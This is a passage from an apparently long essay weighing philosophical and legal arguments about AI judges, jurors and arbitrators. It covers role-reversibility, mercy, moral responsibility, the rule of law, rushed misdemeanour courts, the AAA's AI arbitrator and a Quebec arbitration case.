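People can govern themselves through hired help, though. Members of a housing co-operative who pay an outside firm to settle noise disputes still run the co-operative. Voters who amended their constitution to appoint AI judges, as Volokh suggests, might say the same. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that if voters chose a king, his courts would not count as self-rule just because of the vote. The main difference is that the co-operative's members can dismiss the firm. If that difference is what matters, an AI court undermines self-rule only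 to the extent that the public would struggle to close it, and a cheap court that heard millions of cases a year might be very hard to close.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from similar ideals and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They draw on theories in which people are free and equal when nobody dominates them or ranks above them, and argue that automated systems help by removing the need for officials' discretion. A tenant in front of a human judge is subject to the judge's will, even if the two could have been in each other's positions, which is all that role-reversibility requires. But the people who write and maintain the machine may also dominate the tenant, from further away. Pasquale observes that some of the strongest enthusiasm for computing people's guilt or "trustworthiness" is found in authoritarian legal systems, which is at least a reason to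 worry that automation can leave a hierarchy in place.

### Why the jury is their main example

Jurors come from the public, hear a case and go home. A juror who helps to convict a burglar this month could be on trial next year, whereas a judge may spend decades judging others. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this explains some of the jury's core features and is one of the best reasons for keeping it, though they do not claim, at least not in any strong sense, that juries arose for this reason. In a passage that Pasquale quotes, they write that jurors respond to judging "as humans, not as officials". On their view, a jury trial makes the legal system acknowledge what judgement does to people, even when a judge sitting alone would have reached the same verdict. The jury scholar Sonali Chakravarti writes in a 2026 article carried by ArcaMax that, since the Middle Ages, jurors have had to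 grapple with the weight of finding someone guilty, and sometimes with doubts about whether the punishment is legitimate.

Before ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acquitted a teenager in the North Carolina mock trial, the defence lawyer asked the court to dismiss the case because her client was entitled to an "impartial and human jury". The judge refused, relying on a fictional 2035 statute. According to UNC School of Law, Eisha Jain, a law professor on the panel that followed, said jurors should think about how they made judgements when they were 15. She also doubted that AI jurors would realise they could acquit someone because the case did not belong in a criminal court.

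Neither of Jain's points is quite about role-reversibility. Developers could tell an AI juror about the power to acquit against the evidence, and a perfect one would use it well. Having once been 15 gives a juror relevant experience, but it doesn't mean the juror could face the same prosecution now. A juror of 70 remembers being a teenager but can no longer be tried in a juvenile court, and a childless juror can convict a parent of neglect. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument requires jurors to live under the same criminal law as the defendant, whether or not they have had similar experiences.

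Jurors could also be put on trial themselves, but defendants often cannot serve on a jury. The defendant in the mock trial was 17, too young for an American jury, and a foreign visitor on trial in the United States may never become eligible for one. Such a visitor cannot say that it just happens to be somebody else's turn to judge. If these trials are legitimate, it must be enough that the people judging could be judged, which keeps only half of the original idea that citizens take turns.

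Most American defendants never face a jury, because they plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence. Joseph Kennedy, who designed the mock trial, said we should compare an AI trial with no trial at all. He still opposes AI jurors, because he thinks people want and need other humans to judge them when their liberty is at stake. Henderson (2025), in *In Defense of Pardons*, calls the present system "woefully non-role-reversible". The ideal of role-reversibility therefore counts against much of what AI would replace, as well as against AI. Someone who holds that ideal can say the remedy is more jury trials. Until a state pays for them, a defendant might reasonably prefer a prompt trial by an AI jury to a plea deal.

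### What a robot defendant would need

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson joke, for "sci-fi enthusiasts," that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and robot judges when it has robot defendants. Anyone who believed that only human beings may judge would say the system will never be ready. The joke commits Brennan-Marquez and Henderson to allowing that a machine could qualify, though greater intelligence would not bring it any closer to qualifying.

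Legal standing is the easiest part. A legislature could make AI systems liable to prosecution, much as courts can already fine companies. That change alone might do more harm than good. Pasquale cites a warning by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that corporations could use robots with legal personality as "liability shields", so that the robot is blamed while the business carries on as before.

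The robot would therefore need something to lose, such as money, computing power or the freedom to choose its work. Pasquale doubts that taking these things away would punish it. He argues that a robot on its way to jail could only simulate remorse, because emotional response depends on having a body. That requirement may be too strict. A fine might wreck a machine's long-term plans, and the machine might go to great lengths to avoid one, without feeling anything. Whether this counts as vulnerability depends on why vulnerability matters. Wrecked plans may be enough if a judge only has to be bound by the law and by penalties that constrain it, but if a judge has to face what the prisoner faces, the machine must be able to suffer.

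A court also needs someone it can punish. *What is it like to be a Judge*, a preprint, describes a "versioning problem", in which a developer may retrain or replace the model that decided a case before anyone hears the appeal. A robot defendant would raise the same difficulty. If one of a thousand running copies of a model committed fraud, the court could punish that copy, but the other 999, with the same memories and dispositions up to the day of the crime, would keep running. People fear prison partly because they can't get the years back, but a convicted copy would lose very little from a ten-year sentence if its owner could restore it from a backup made before the sentence began.

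Even a robot that could suffer and lasted long enough might not be subject to the laws it applied to others. It could commit fraud or steal data, but it could not drive home drunk, neglect a baby or overstay a visa. Robots could then judge one another, and perhaps human fraudsters, but they could not themselves be judged under the laws involved in most criminal cases. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that living under the criminal law in general is enough. They probably have to, because few human judges are at much risk of deportation.

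Vulnerability is not enough to qualify someone as a judge, who must also understand the case. Courts in medieval France tried pigs for killing children and had some of them hanged, but pigs cannot understand a case. The machines people actually propose as judges are better than pigs at understanding but less vulnerable, so the second test gives an unusual result here. Understanding and good reasoning, the capacities that Davis and Ebrahimi Afrouzi worry about, would not answer this objection. An ability to suffer might, but only if the machine also had a persisting identity and the law made it answerable. The objection is therefore mind-dependent, but a machine with the right mind would still need a change in its legal position.

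It would also be strange to build a role-reversible AI judge. Engineers would have to make a machine that could be hurt so that it could qualify for a job it already did perfectly, and courts would have to be willing to hurt it. The machine would not be vulnerable unless the threat was serious, but then the legal system would have created new victims to make its judges acceptable. A society might reasonably prefer AI judges without role-reversibility, or no AI judges, to role-reversible ones.

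### Would role-reversibility still have a purpose?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi opposes AI judges because they lack a rationale, but he rejects the role-reversibility argument against them. In his 2023 reply, he calls role-reversibility a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and argues that AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. Role-reversibility could then be necessary for democracy while humans do the judging, but unnecessary once machines replace them. More generally, he argues that a formal ideal and its purpose may go together for so long that we stop telling them apart, until a disruptive technology makes it possible to achieve the purpose without the ideal.

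When two children share a cake, a familiar rule has one cut and the other choose first. The rule works because the cutter wants the bigger piece and so has a reason to cut evenly. If a machine with no appetite cut the cake exactly in half, nobody would insist that it take the last slice. Human judges may likewise need to live under the law they apply because they would otherwise be tempted to exploit their exemption or forget how the law burdens people. A machine with no interests of its own would gain nothing from an exemption.

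The people who control the machine do have interests, so the temptation remains. But they can be sued and prosecuted too. A country could require the AI judge's programmers, its owners and the ministers who approved it to take their own disputes to it, with no private alternative. That would keep some of what role-reversibility protects, because the people who decide how the machine judges would also be judged by it. The rule would be harder to enforce than it sounds, because rich people can often settle disputes out of court.

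This reply works against any purpose we can describe without mentioning who judges, such as accuracy, care or the absence of a privileged class, but it fails if the purpose is for the people to do the judging themselves, since nothing else could achieve that. A family that values cooking dinner together would not get what it wants from a better restaurant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can therefore defend their position by insisting that self-rule includes carrying out judgement as well as authorising it. They would still have to explain why it includes judging but not, say, calculating everyone's income tax.

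### Mercy as a feeling, a pattern of decisions and a power

In their published answer, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) instead argue that role-reversibility "facilitates mercy", that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. They trace the idea through Greek and Roman thought from Anaximander to Aristotle and Seneca. Aristotle held that equity corrects the law when its general wording fails in a particular case, and Seneca wrote a treatise on clemency, *De clementia*.

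The answer accepts Ebrahimi Afrouzi's terms, since it rests on a substantive end and the claim that no AI judge could secure that end by other means. But it also makes role-reversibility valuable for what it leads to, so the argument now needs support for the claims that machines cannot be merciful and that exposure to the law makes people more merciful.

Brennan-Marquez has since explained what he means by mercy in a lecture, summarised in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He contrasted justice, which concerns what people deserve, with mercy, which is by definition undeserved and cannot be fully explained by legal rules. According to the summary, the merciful side of judgement will be "far harder to automate" than the rest. That is a weaker claim than saying it can't be automated, though the wording may be the law school's and not his.

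Law360 Canada's *Artificial vs. authentic intelligence* describes the case of a mother on welfare who drinks most of a bottle of wine at home. On her way to bed, she remembers that her cheque was due that day. She drives to the mailbox at the end of her driveway and lands in the ditch, and a police officer arrives two minutes later. Her lawyer asks for the minimum sentence, but even that means a fine she cannot pay and a year without a licence, which would penalise her children too.

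Mercy might be a feeling, in which case the judge has to be moved by the mother's situation. A machine that felt nothing could not then be merciful, but a conscious one could, so automation would not be impossible in principle. Seneca instead regarded pity as a weakness and defined clemency as restraint in someone with the power to punish. The mother's case supports him up to a point, since a judge who wept and then imposed the full sentence would have shown her no mercy. But a judge who let her off in order to get to lunch would not have shown her mercy either, so the leniency has to come from some concern for her. Barrozo (2007), in *Punishing Cruelly*, credits Seneca with the first account of cruelty in punishment that looks to the person who punishes, and it seems right that both cruelty and mercy are partly about the punisher. Floridi and Véliz disagree about whether a machine could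 have this concern without feeling anything.

If mercy is a pattern of lenient decisions, machines can produce it. *ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written Chinese court judgments, checks whether the reasoning recognises any ground for leniency, such as remorse, compensation or the victim's forgiveness. By Brennan-Marquez's definition, however, a regular discount for confessing is justice, because the offender has earned it, and mercy must be leniency that no rule requires. A program could produce that too, by letting off one offender in twenty at random, but this would not be mercy, because nobody would be sparing the offender out of concern for her.

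If the judge has a reason for sparing the mother, for instance that she only meant to drive the length of her own driveway, someone can write the reason down and a machine can apply it to the next person who does the same. If the judge has no reason, the next defendant can fairly ask why she wasn't spared too. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson might reply that a reason can make mercy appropriate without making it compulsory, so a judge may spare one defendant without being bound to spare everyone like her. This is a coherent view of mercy, but it gives defendants less protection than a rule would. It is also hard to reconcile with Seneca's view that clemency, though free of legal formulas, settles on what is most just.

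*The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice* (2026) describes another way machines might be unmerciful. Predictive systems can become a "technological hard heart" that keeps judging people by their history, while human judgements soften as people forget, form new relationships or have experiences that change their minds. This is a real danger in a system that scores people for bail and parole. A legislature can order the deletion of old convictions, which would remove them from the system more completely than a person would forget them. But the system would not revise its assessment of a particular man, as a person might after getting to know him, unless its developers had built it to.

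Mercy might instead be the power to give up a punishment one is entitled to insist on, much as only a creditor can forgive a debt. When a bank's software cancels a debt on the bank's instructions, it is the bank that forgives it. If the right to punish belongs to the people, perhaps only one of them can forgo it on behalf of the rest. On this reading, an AI lacks the standing to be merciful, however kind it may be. A statute could give it the legal power to reduce sentences, just as a bank could let its software decide which debts to cancel. To deny that the result would be mercy, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would have to say that nobody outside the community can forgive on its behalf. But that is very close to saying that nobody outside the community can judge on its behalf, which is the conclusion they were using mercy to support.

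The power reading also explains what goes wrong for the mother. If the law fixes a minimum sentence, neither a human judge nor a program can go below it, and only a pardon would help. Osler (2026), in *American Mercy*, values clemency partly because it can soften harsh laws. Henderson defends pardons too, though he worries that they let one powerful official override the people's will.

His defence makes it harder to believe that mercy comes from role-reversibility. Drawing on Seneca and the story of Jonah, he says that pardons might be needed even in a truly role-reversible system, because people tend towards anger. Seneca addressed his treatise to the emperor Nero, whom no Roman court could try. In the story of Jonah, God spares Nineveh, while Jonah, a man, is angry. In both cases, the one with the power to show mercy is above the law. Ordinary people, who are subject to the law, may be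 harsher, since a juror who thinks "that could have been me" may be thinking of the victim. The Cato Institute is more hopeful, arguing that better informed and more powerful juries would bring more mercy into criminal cases. Comparing juries' and judges' decisions in similar cases could test this, and the answer might vary with the crime.

Even if machines could never be merciful, it would not follow that they wronged the people they sentenced. In *To the shoemakers and the ship builders*, Tasioulas (2025) gives mercy as an example of an important value that we do not think we have a right to. The mother could complain of an unjust sentence, but not simply that the judge declined to be merciful. She might still claim a right to a judge capable of mercy. If she has no such right, the loss falls on the public, whose courts would have become less humane, and the public could weigh that loss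 against shorter delays or fewer wrongful convictions.

### An eviction before a judge who will never rent

Suppose a tenant falls two months behind on rent after a hospital stay, and the landlord asks the court for possession of the flat. The law entitles the landlord to it, but the judge may postpone the eviction by up to six weeks for hardship. The judge is wealthy, owns her house outright and will never be a tenant again. An AI judge would never be a tenant either, so Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have to explain why she may hear the case but the AI may not.

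They could say that housing law applies to her as it does to everyone else, since a court could evict her if she rented a flat and stopped paying. This is true, but Anatole France mocked this kind of equality when he wrote that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. A machine could also meet this condition on paper. A legislature could let AI systems lease the buildings that house their servers and make them liable to eviction for unpaid rent, but no tenant would feel any closer to the judge because of it.

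Alternatively, they could require a real risk. The judge might lose her money through divorce or fraud and have to rent, and nothing comparable could happen to today's AI. But the chance may be one in several thousand, and it is hard to believe that the legitimacy of her ruling depends on it. If it did, a judge with gambling debts would have more authority than one with a secure pension. Requiring a substantial risk would also disqualify many judges from many cases, including most of those about welfare benefits and immigration detention. And if the judge rents out flats, she can most easily imagine herself as the landlord.

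The judge differs from the machine in more general ways. She needs somewhere to live and knows what it would be to lose it. She is also answerable to other courts for her debts, her driving and the way she treats her children. No present AI is vulnerable in these ways. Some philosophers make shared vulnerability a part of respect, but that is a separate argument. Her knowledge of what a home means is the human experience that Weizenbaum and Lederberg cared about, and a judge who was immune from the law could have it too. Her exposure to other courts shows that she is a member of the community the law governs, but it has little to do with the law of eviction.

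So role-reversibility separates the AI from the homeowner only if we ask whether each judge lives under the law as a whole, and that may not comfort the tenant much. An AI that granted the six weeks whenever hardship justified it would serve this tenant better than a homeowner who rarely thought to. We could remind the homeowner that she lives under the same law, but that might not move her. Anyone who takes the ideal seriously has reason to be dissatisfied with both judges and to want some of the people deciding evictions to be renters.

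## A life sentence handed down without a moral agent

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson object to a judge who could never be in the defendant's place. Christine Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University, objects that when an AI passes sentence, nobody takes responsibility for the decision. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), she discusses a person sentenced to life in prison and a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment. She assumes that human experts would agree with the AI in both cases, but argues that the AI has still wronged these people.

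### A correct decision that nobody owns

Susienka doubts that AI can ever be free of human values, since people choose its training data and decide which errors matter most. But her main argument would apply even to an AI without bias or error. She writes in the abstract that in some cases a decision by a non-human "would itself be an injustice", however good the decision was.

The injustice is a lack of recognition respect. The philosopher Stephen Darwall used this term in 1977 to explain how we can owe everyone equal respect and yet respect some people more than others. We respect a skilled surgeon more than a careless one because the skilled surgeon does better work. Darwall called this appraisal respect. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to treat them. A judge who despises a murderer still owes him recognition respect.

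On Susienka's account, a court shows this respect only if a moral agent bears the moral weight of the sentence, which means endorsing it for this particular man, knowing what it will do to his life. An official who reads out a machine's result has not done this, even if he reads it kindly.

Susienka's complaint differs from the familiar worry about a "responsibility gap", which is that there may be nobody we can fairly blame when an autonomous machine does harm. Legislators could fill that gap by making a minister liable for every wrongful sentence. The complaint would remain, because it applies even when the sentence is right and there is nothing to blame anyone for. It is also clear who should have acted, since judges already have duties to the defendants in their courtrooms. A father who sends a gifted speaker to tell his daughter that her mother has died fails her in a similar way, even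 if the speaker finds better words than he would have.

Judges could consult AI without failing defendants like this. A judge who reads the file, studies the AI's draft and comes to agree with it has endorsed the sentence. This is true even if the AI is perfect and she would be wrong whenever she disagreed, just as a mathematician who works through somebody else's flawless proof comes to accept the theorem herself. Susienka worries that judges won't study the file and the draft this carefully. She quotes Karen Yeung, who warned in a Council of Europe study that people who supervise such systems may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for something they only partly control.

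The patient example fits the argument less well. Susienka bases the duty to decide partly on existing relationships, such as a doctor's with a patient, but the treating doctor is usually not the person who refuses to pay. An insurance company's reviewer may never meet the patient. If the duty comes from the relationship, the patient has a weaker complaint than the prisoner. Susienka could instead base the duty on how much is at stake, but then may not need the relationship at all.

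The patient would also probably not have felt wronged if a machine had approved her treatment without anybody bearing the weight of the decision. So an insurer might let AI grant claims by itself but allow only a person to refuse them. Courts could not copy this so easily, because an acquittal can hurt the victim, and Susienka accepts that judges owe victims respect too.

### Could a machine show respect?

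Weizenbaum's appeal to respect left open whether a court can show respect without a mind behind it, and ordinary usage doesn't settle this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) observes that drivers can respect a speed limit by keeping to it, and that a law against torture expresses respect for persons although a law has no attitudes. But it also describes a teenager who is polite to a friend's parents only to get the car, and most of us would say she doesn't respect them.

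A defender of AI courts could therefore say that the legislature shows defendants respect by giving them a careful hearing, reasons for the decision and an appeal. Susienka could answer that the legislature knows nothing about the individual defendant. That is a good answer if the sentence depends on the defendant's history, but a weaker one if the law fixes the sentence. When murder carries a mandatory life sentence, legislators have already chosen the punishment, and a human judge can do little more than announce it.

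If respect does require an attitude, the objection depends on the machine's mind. Susienka accepts that some AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she denies that they can reflect on themselves or take on responsibility. A machine that could do both might be fit to impose a life sentence. It might also have to be conscious, since she wants the judge to appreciate the stakes and says that such a decision "ought not leave us cold". Véliz would agree that this requires feeling, whereas Floridi and Sanders require only a more modest kind of agency.

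Susienka adds that even if a machine could bear the weight, we might be wrong to pass it to something that lacks the obligations people have to one another. But a machine could acquire some of these obligations. A human judge owes even a stranger a fair hearing because she holds the office, and a machine that was a moral agent might owe the same if it held that office. Being a judge would not make it a fellow citizen, though. If self-rule requires citizens to do the judging themselves, they would neglect that duty by appointing a machine, whatever its mind was like, because it would not be a member of the community.

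She also says that AI does not share the vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. If vulnerability matters because it produces compassion, a machine that was compassionate for some other reason would be just as suitable. The claim that sharing vulnerability matters in itself needs its own defence, as role-reversibility did, and it might disqualify even a machine with a full mind for being unable to get cancer or grow old.

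One of Susienka's complaints is that an AI would judge her by her zip code and her parents' actions, when "I deserve a judgment about my case". This criticism is fair for a program that scores defendants on a few characteristics, but less so for a language model that reads the whole trial record. Human judges and doctors also learn from earlier cases, and a perfect AI would take account of whatever made her case different.

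### Judges who answer for their rulings

In his August 2026 lecture, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Vos said that resisting some uses of AI is essential to the rule of law. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas had already tried to explain why replacing judges with AI might damage it. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), he deliberately chooses the definition of the rule of law most favourable to machines, which covers only formal requirements, such as public, clear and stable laws that officials follow as announced.

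AI might meet the last requirement better than people do. Tasioulas discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that algorithms eliminate "noise", or unwanted variation between decisions. In one American study of asylum applications randomly assigned to judges, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An algorithm would at least give the same answer to identical applications.

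Tasioulas replies that it also matters how a court reaches its decision. He argues that the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's rational autonomy, meaning their capacity to step back from their desires, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their conclusion. He quotes Plato's comparison of two doctors. The doctor who treats free citizens explains the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees, while the slaves' doctor prescribes by trial and error and hurries off to the next patient. Even if both prescribed the right medicine, only the first would have treated the patient as someone who can reason.

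Tasioulas argues in part, much as Ebrahimi Afrouzi does, that a judge's legal reasons should be what actually led to the ruling. But he would still object to an older kind of program that applied written rules and could show exactly how they produced the result. Such a program has not committed itself to the law or to its decision, so it cannot answer for the decision to the losing party. Its designers can answer for having built it, and officials for having adopted it. Tasioulas thinks this accountability is valuable but different, because they answer to everyone the system affects and have not decided any particular case.

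Tasioulas finds some support in the psychologist Mandeep Dhami's report that offenders she has worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami disagrees with them, but Tasioulas sees some wisdom in wanting to be judged by someone who can take responsibility. There are less flattering explanations, since a guilty defendant may prefer a judge who is more likely to make mistakes.

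Tasioulas's third concern is reciprocity. When judges and citizens guide their conduct by the same law, each recognises the other as able to reason. He describes this as a relation between human beings in general and, more narrowly, between members of one political community. A machine with rational autonomy might take part in something very like the general relation, but it would still have to be a member of the community to take part in the political one.

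Tasioulas denies that such a machine is coming, even if engineers build the kind of AGI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell anticipates. Russell defines intelligence as skill in achieving goals, so his AGI might devote itself to making paper clips and never question whether that was worth doing. This shows only that Russell's definition does not require rational autonomy. In a footnote, Tasioulas himself asks why a genuinely superintelligent system would fail to recognise objective values. If it recognised them and could commit itself to the law, his objection about answerability would not apply to it.

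Kristina Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, responded to Tasioulas at the Australian Academy of Law's event *What's Wrong With AI Judges?* in September 2025. In her *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, she notes that juries don't explain their verdicts, which also troubled Ebrahimi Afrouzi, and that nobody can check whether jurors followed the judge's directions. Since the public accepts juries, she suggests that the trouble with automated decisions may be that they lack the "human and moral framework" that people associate with justice.

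Juries are easier to reconcile with Susienka's view than with Tasioulas's. Jurors who know what a conviction means can bear its weight without giving a reason, but the defendant never learns whether they considered his arguments. Stern's suggestion also combines two requirements, that the framework be human and that it be moral. An AI that was a moral agent could supply the moral part without being human, and Stern does not say which part the public would miss.

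She adds that the comparison may depend on the country. Where politicians pressure judges, a human judge's stated reasons may hide the real ones, and an AI might be preferable. But a government that controls its judges might also control whoever builds the AI.

### What delegation does to the people who delegate

Susienka's second claim is that handing these decisions to machines degrades the people who do it. The philosopher John Dewey wrote in 1937 that democracy weakens when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. Susienka fears they will lose it if machines make society's gravest decisions for them. She also thinks that applying a law keeps people asking whether it is a good one. A judge who has to face a nineteen-year-old and send him to prison for life may begin to doubt the law that requires it. Nobody is put in that position if a machine passes the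 sentence.

Earlier critics complained that officials who delegate avoid guilt. Susienka is more concerned that people will lose the ability to judge. Tasioulas reports a similar worry, that discussing imaginary cases does not train people as well as making real decisions, and that a society out of practice could no longer tell whether its machines were following the law.

A better AI would not answer this objection, and might worsen the problem by giving people less reason to intervene. A conscious AI would not help either, since people would get no more practice. The objection therefore passes both tests, but it applies to more than AI. Most citizens already leave judging to a small profession. If this has not degraded them, it is unclear why replacing the professionals would. The loss would be clearest for the judges themselves, but defendants may reasonably think that courts do not exist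 for the judges' benefit.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons nevertheless take the judges' loss seriously. They distinguish the intrinsic dignity that every human being has from the social dignity that comes with a role. People can fail to honour intrinsic dignity, but nothing can reduce it, so a prisoner sentenced by a machine keeps all of it. A judge can lose social dignity, however, because judges earn their standing largely by reasoning well and explaining their decisions. A judge who relies on an opaque program becomes more like its supervisor, and she may look passive if she follows it or irrational if she rejects it.

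They also doubt that AI can replace advice from colleagues. A judge feels some pressure to reconsider when a respected colleague tells her she is wrong, but she can ignore a program. This is partly a claim about habit, since judges might come to feel the same pressure from a program that had repeatedly caught their mistakes.

Tamez and Symons consider the objection that fairer sentences and fewer prisoners would be worth some loss of status. They answer that present tools offer too few benefits to justify that loss, but this answer would not apply to a perfect AI. They could say that the public must respect judges in order to accept their rulings, but the public might learn to accept a machine's. They also hold that only persons can have the dignity of an office, so an AI that was a person could presumably have it. They would allow AI in court but insist that a human judge keep the final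 decision.

### Noticing what the law has missed

Janna van Grunsven (2026), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* that law at its best teaches people to see others whom they have overlooked. She is concerned that society as a whole may lose this if AI adjudicates. She builds on the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch, who thought that seeing another person justly takes continual effort. The parent of an autistic child, for example, may gradually learn to read gestures that strangers dismiss as meaningless. Similarly, a judge who meets a defendant may notice something that the legal categories leave out.

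Like D'Amato, van Grunsven fears that machines would stop the law from developing. Her concern is that they would repeat the blind spots of past rulings. Human courts change partly because judges mature and partly because younger people replace them. She admits that a programmer might build in a way to update an AI's values, but people would have to agree on the updates and put them into code.

A court can also lose this flexibility while keeping human judges, if the judges aren't free to act on what they see. In 1984 the US Congress passed a law that led to binding sentencing guidelines for federal judges. The guidelines were so mechanical that officials wrote a program to apply them, and van Grunsven quotes the charge that judges became "sentencing machines". The Supreme Court later made the guidelines advisory, though Tamez and Symons report that judges still rely on them heavily.

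Outdated values are a performance problem, since a perfect AI would notice the people earlier courts had missed. Van Grunsven doubts that a machine could do this, because she thinks perceiving people properly requires being affected by them. She relies on enactivism, the theory that minds belong to living bodies with needs of their own. If enactivism is right, this part of her argument depends on consciousness or something close to it. If a machine did notice what others had missed, people could learn from its published opinions as they do from a human judge's, though they might learn less than by looking for themselves.

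Van Grunsven's own evidence suggests that other people sometimes notice what judges miss. After protests by disabled people, Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires employers to make reasonable adjustments. In the decade after it took effect, employers won 92% of the cases that went to court. That figure doesn't prove that the judges were unfair, because employers may have settled the cases they expected to lose. But van Grunsven takes it as a sign that judges failed to see disabled people as the Act intended. If she is right, an AI that applied the Act faithfully might have helped disabled people more than the judges did. She allows that AI could be a "debiasing sparring partner" for judges, pointing out where they tend to misjudge people.

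### The judge with three minutes

All four arguments compare AI with a judge who pays attention, but many defendants do not get one. In *Three-Minute Justice*, Smith and Maddan (2011) studied misdemeanour courts, which handle minor crimes, in 21 Florida counties. At an arraignment, a court tells defendants the charge and asks how they plead. The average arraignment lasted 2.93 minutes, according to *Focus on Florida*, an article from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which published the study. Nearly half a million people a year pass through Florida's misdemeanour courts.

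A judge working at that speed probably doesn't appreciate what each case means to the defendant, see the defendant as an individual or consider the defendant's arguments. If so, these defendants would lose little by having a fair and accurate machine decide their cases. Susienka can reply that the human court wrongs them too, and that the state should hire more judges. This reply is consistent, but it gives no reason to prefer the rushed judge to the machine until the state does so.

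Tasioulas offers one such reason, which is that human courts have value even if judges often fall short, because they could do better and are therefore a fit object of hope. The hope is reasonable if somebody is trying to reduce the caseload, since judges with more time can start listening right away. It means much less to a defendant whose hearing is already over, and a legislature that never intends to pay for more judges could use it as an excuse indefinitely.

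Time is also an imperfect measure of respect. An experienced judge may grasp a simple case in three minutes and lose sleep over it, while another may spend a week on a murder trial and feel nothing. If bearing the weight means feeling it, whether defendants are treated rightly depends on the judge's temperament, and judges who have grown calm in order to keep doing the job may be wronging everyone they sentence. A more plausible requirement is that judges understand the consequences, make up their own minds and stand by the result.

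On that reading, Susienka's argument might even support using AI for minor cases, since she asks for a human decision only where the stakes are high. If machines handled unpaid parking fines, judges would have more time for people who could go to prison. The danger is that courts would also use AI to speed up serious cases. Stern cites a report that judges in some Chinese courts review and sign judgments drafted by a platform called Phoenix, which has handled more than 15,000 cases. A judge given three minutes to review a draft life sentence could satisfy a rule requiring a human decision but bear none of the moral weight of that decision.

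### The defendant who prefers the machine

Suppose an innocent woman is on trial for murder, and that human judges wrongly convict five in every hundred innocent defendants while the AI wrongly convicts only one. She asks for the AI. Refusing her because her dignity requires a human judge would be a strange way to respect her, since it would override her considered choice about the rest of her life.

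Susienka largely concedes this. She does not think we should stop people from choosing AI judges, and mentions people who have suffered bias in countries that apply the law unfairly. The concession fits her theory, because taking a defendant's choice seriously is one way to recognise them as a person. It also fits Tasioulas's, since a court that values rational autonomy has reason to let defendants exercise it. But it means the right to a human decision belongs to the defendant, who can waive it.

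The victim's family may still want a person to decide, and Susienka's claim about delegation concerns everyone subject to the court. But these complaints would have to be very strong to justify exposing an innocent woman to five times the risk of a life sentence. Susienka and Tasioulas both allow that AI's benefits may sometimes outweigh what people lose, and their arguments are most persuasive when the human judge is about as accurate as the machine.

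Letting defendants choose between a human judge and a machine could also make that choice less free. Innocent defendants would have good reason to pick the more accurate judge, while guilty ones might prefer the one more likely to make a mistake. Prosecutors and the public would soon suspect anyone who asked for a human. An innocent man who wanted another person to hear him might then choose the machine to avoid looking guilty. To protect his choice, a court would have to keep it secret from whoever decided his case.

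## Arbitrators who hand their decision to AI

Susienka would let a defendant choose an AI judge, but only the state could offer one. In arbitration, the parties already choose a private judge, the arbitrator, whose decision (called an award) binds them. Courts will usually enforce the award without reviewing whether it was right. If consent can remove the objection to AI judges anywhere, it should do so here. One American organisation now offers to have AI draft awards if both sides agree. In two disputes, in Quebec and California, a party complained that a human arbitrator had secretly left the work to AI.

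### An AI arbitrator that both sides must choose

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body, released its AI arbitrator in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool that a major arbitral institution had deployed to generate awards. It handles only two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents, without a hearing. The association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) explains that the developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Diana Didia, the association's chief technology officer, said they wanted something that could "emulate human judgment".

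The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out how a case proceeds. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. The AI then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator. After that, the parties see only the final award. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit the summary. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can respond. Finally, it drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues.

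If either side refuses to use the AI, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. A party that expects to lose may see little reason to agree to a quicker decision. There seem to be no later reports of a first award, but arbitration is confidential, so an award could have gone unnoticed. The association had planned to extend the tool to other industries and larger claims during 2026, but at mid-year it still covered only construction. The association has also introduced a simulator that a single party can use to get a non-binding prediction before filing a claim.

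The American Arbitration Association says its AI arbitrator makes cases 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. These figures come from testing and already appeared in its fact sheet *Understanding the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025), from the month before the tool's release.

### The Quebec award with invented authorities

Michel Jeanniot, an arbitrator in Quebec, used AI without telling the parties. Centre de Santé Osman, which provides accommodation for adults in care, claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for a period when it had beds available but was not paid. The authority refused in 2021. Their agreement gave Osman or its trade association, ARIHQ, 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement, but ARIHQ gave notice nearly three years later. The agreement also required the parties to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten. After a half-day hearing in July 2025,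 Jeanniot dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

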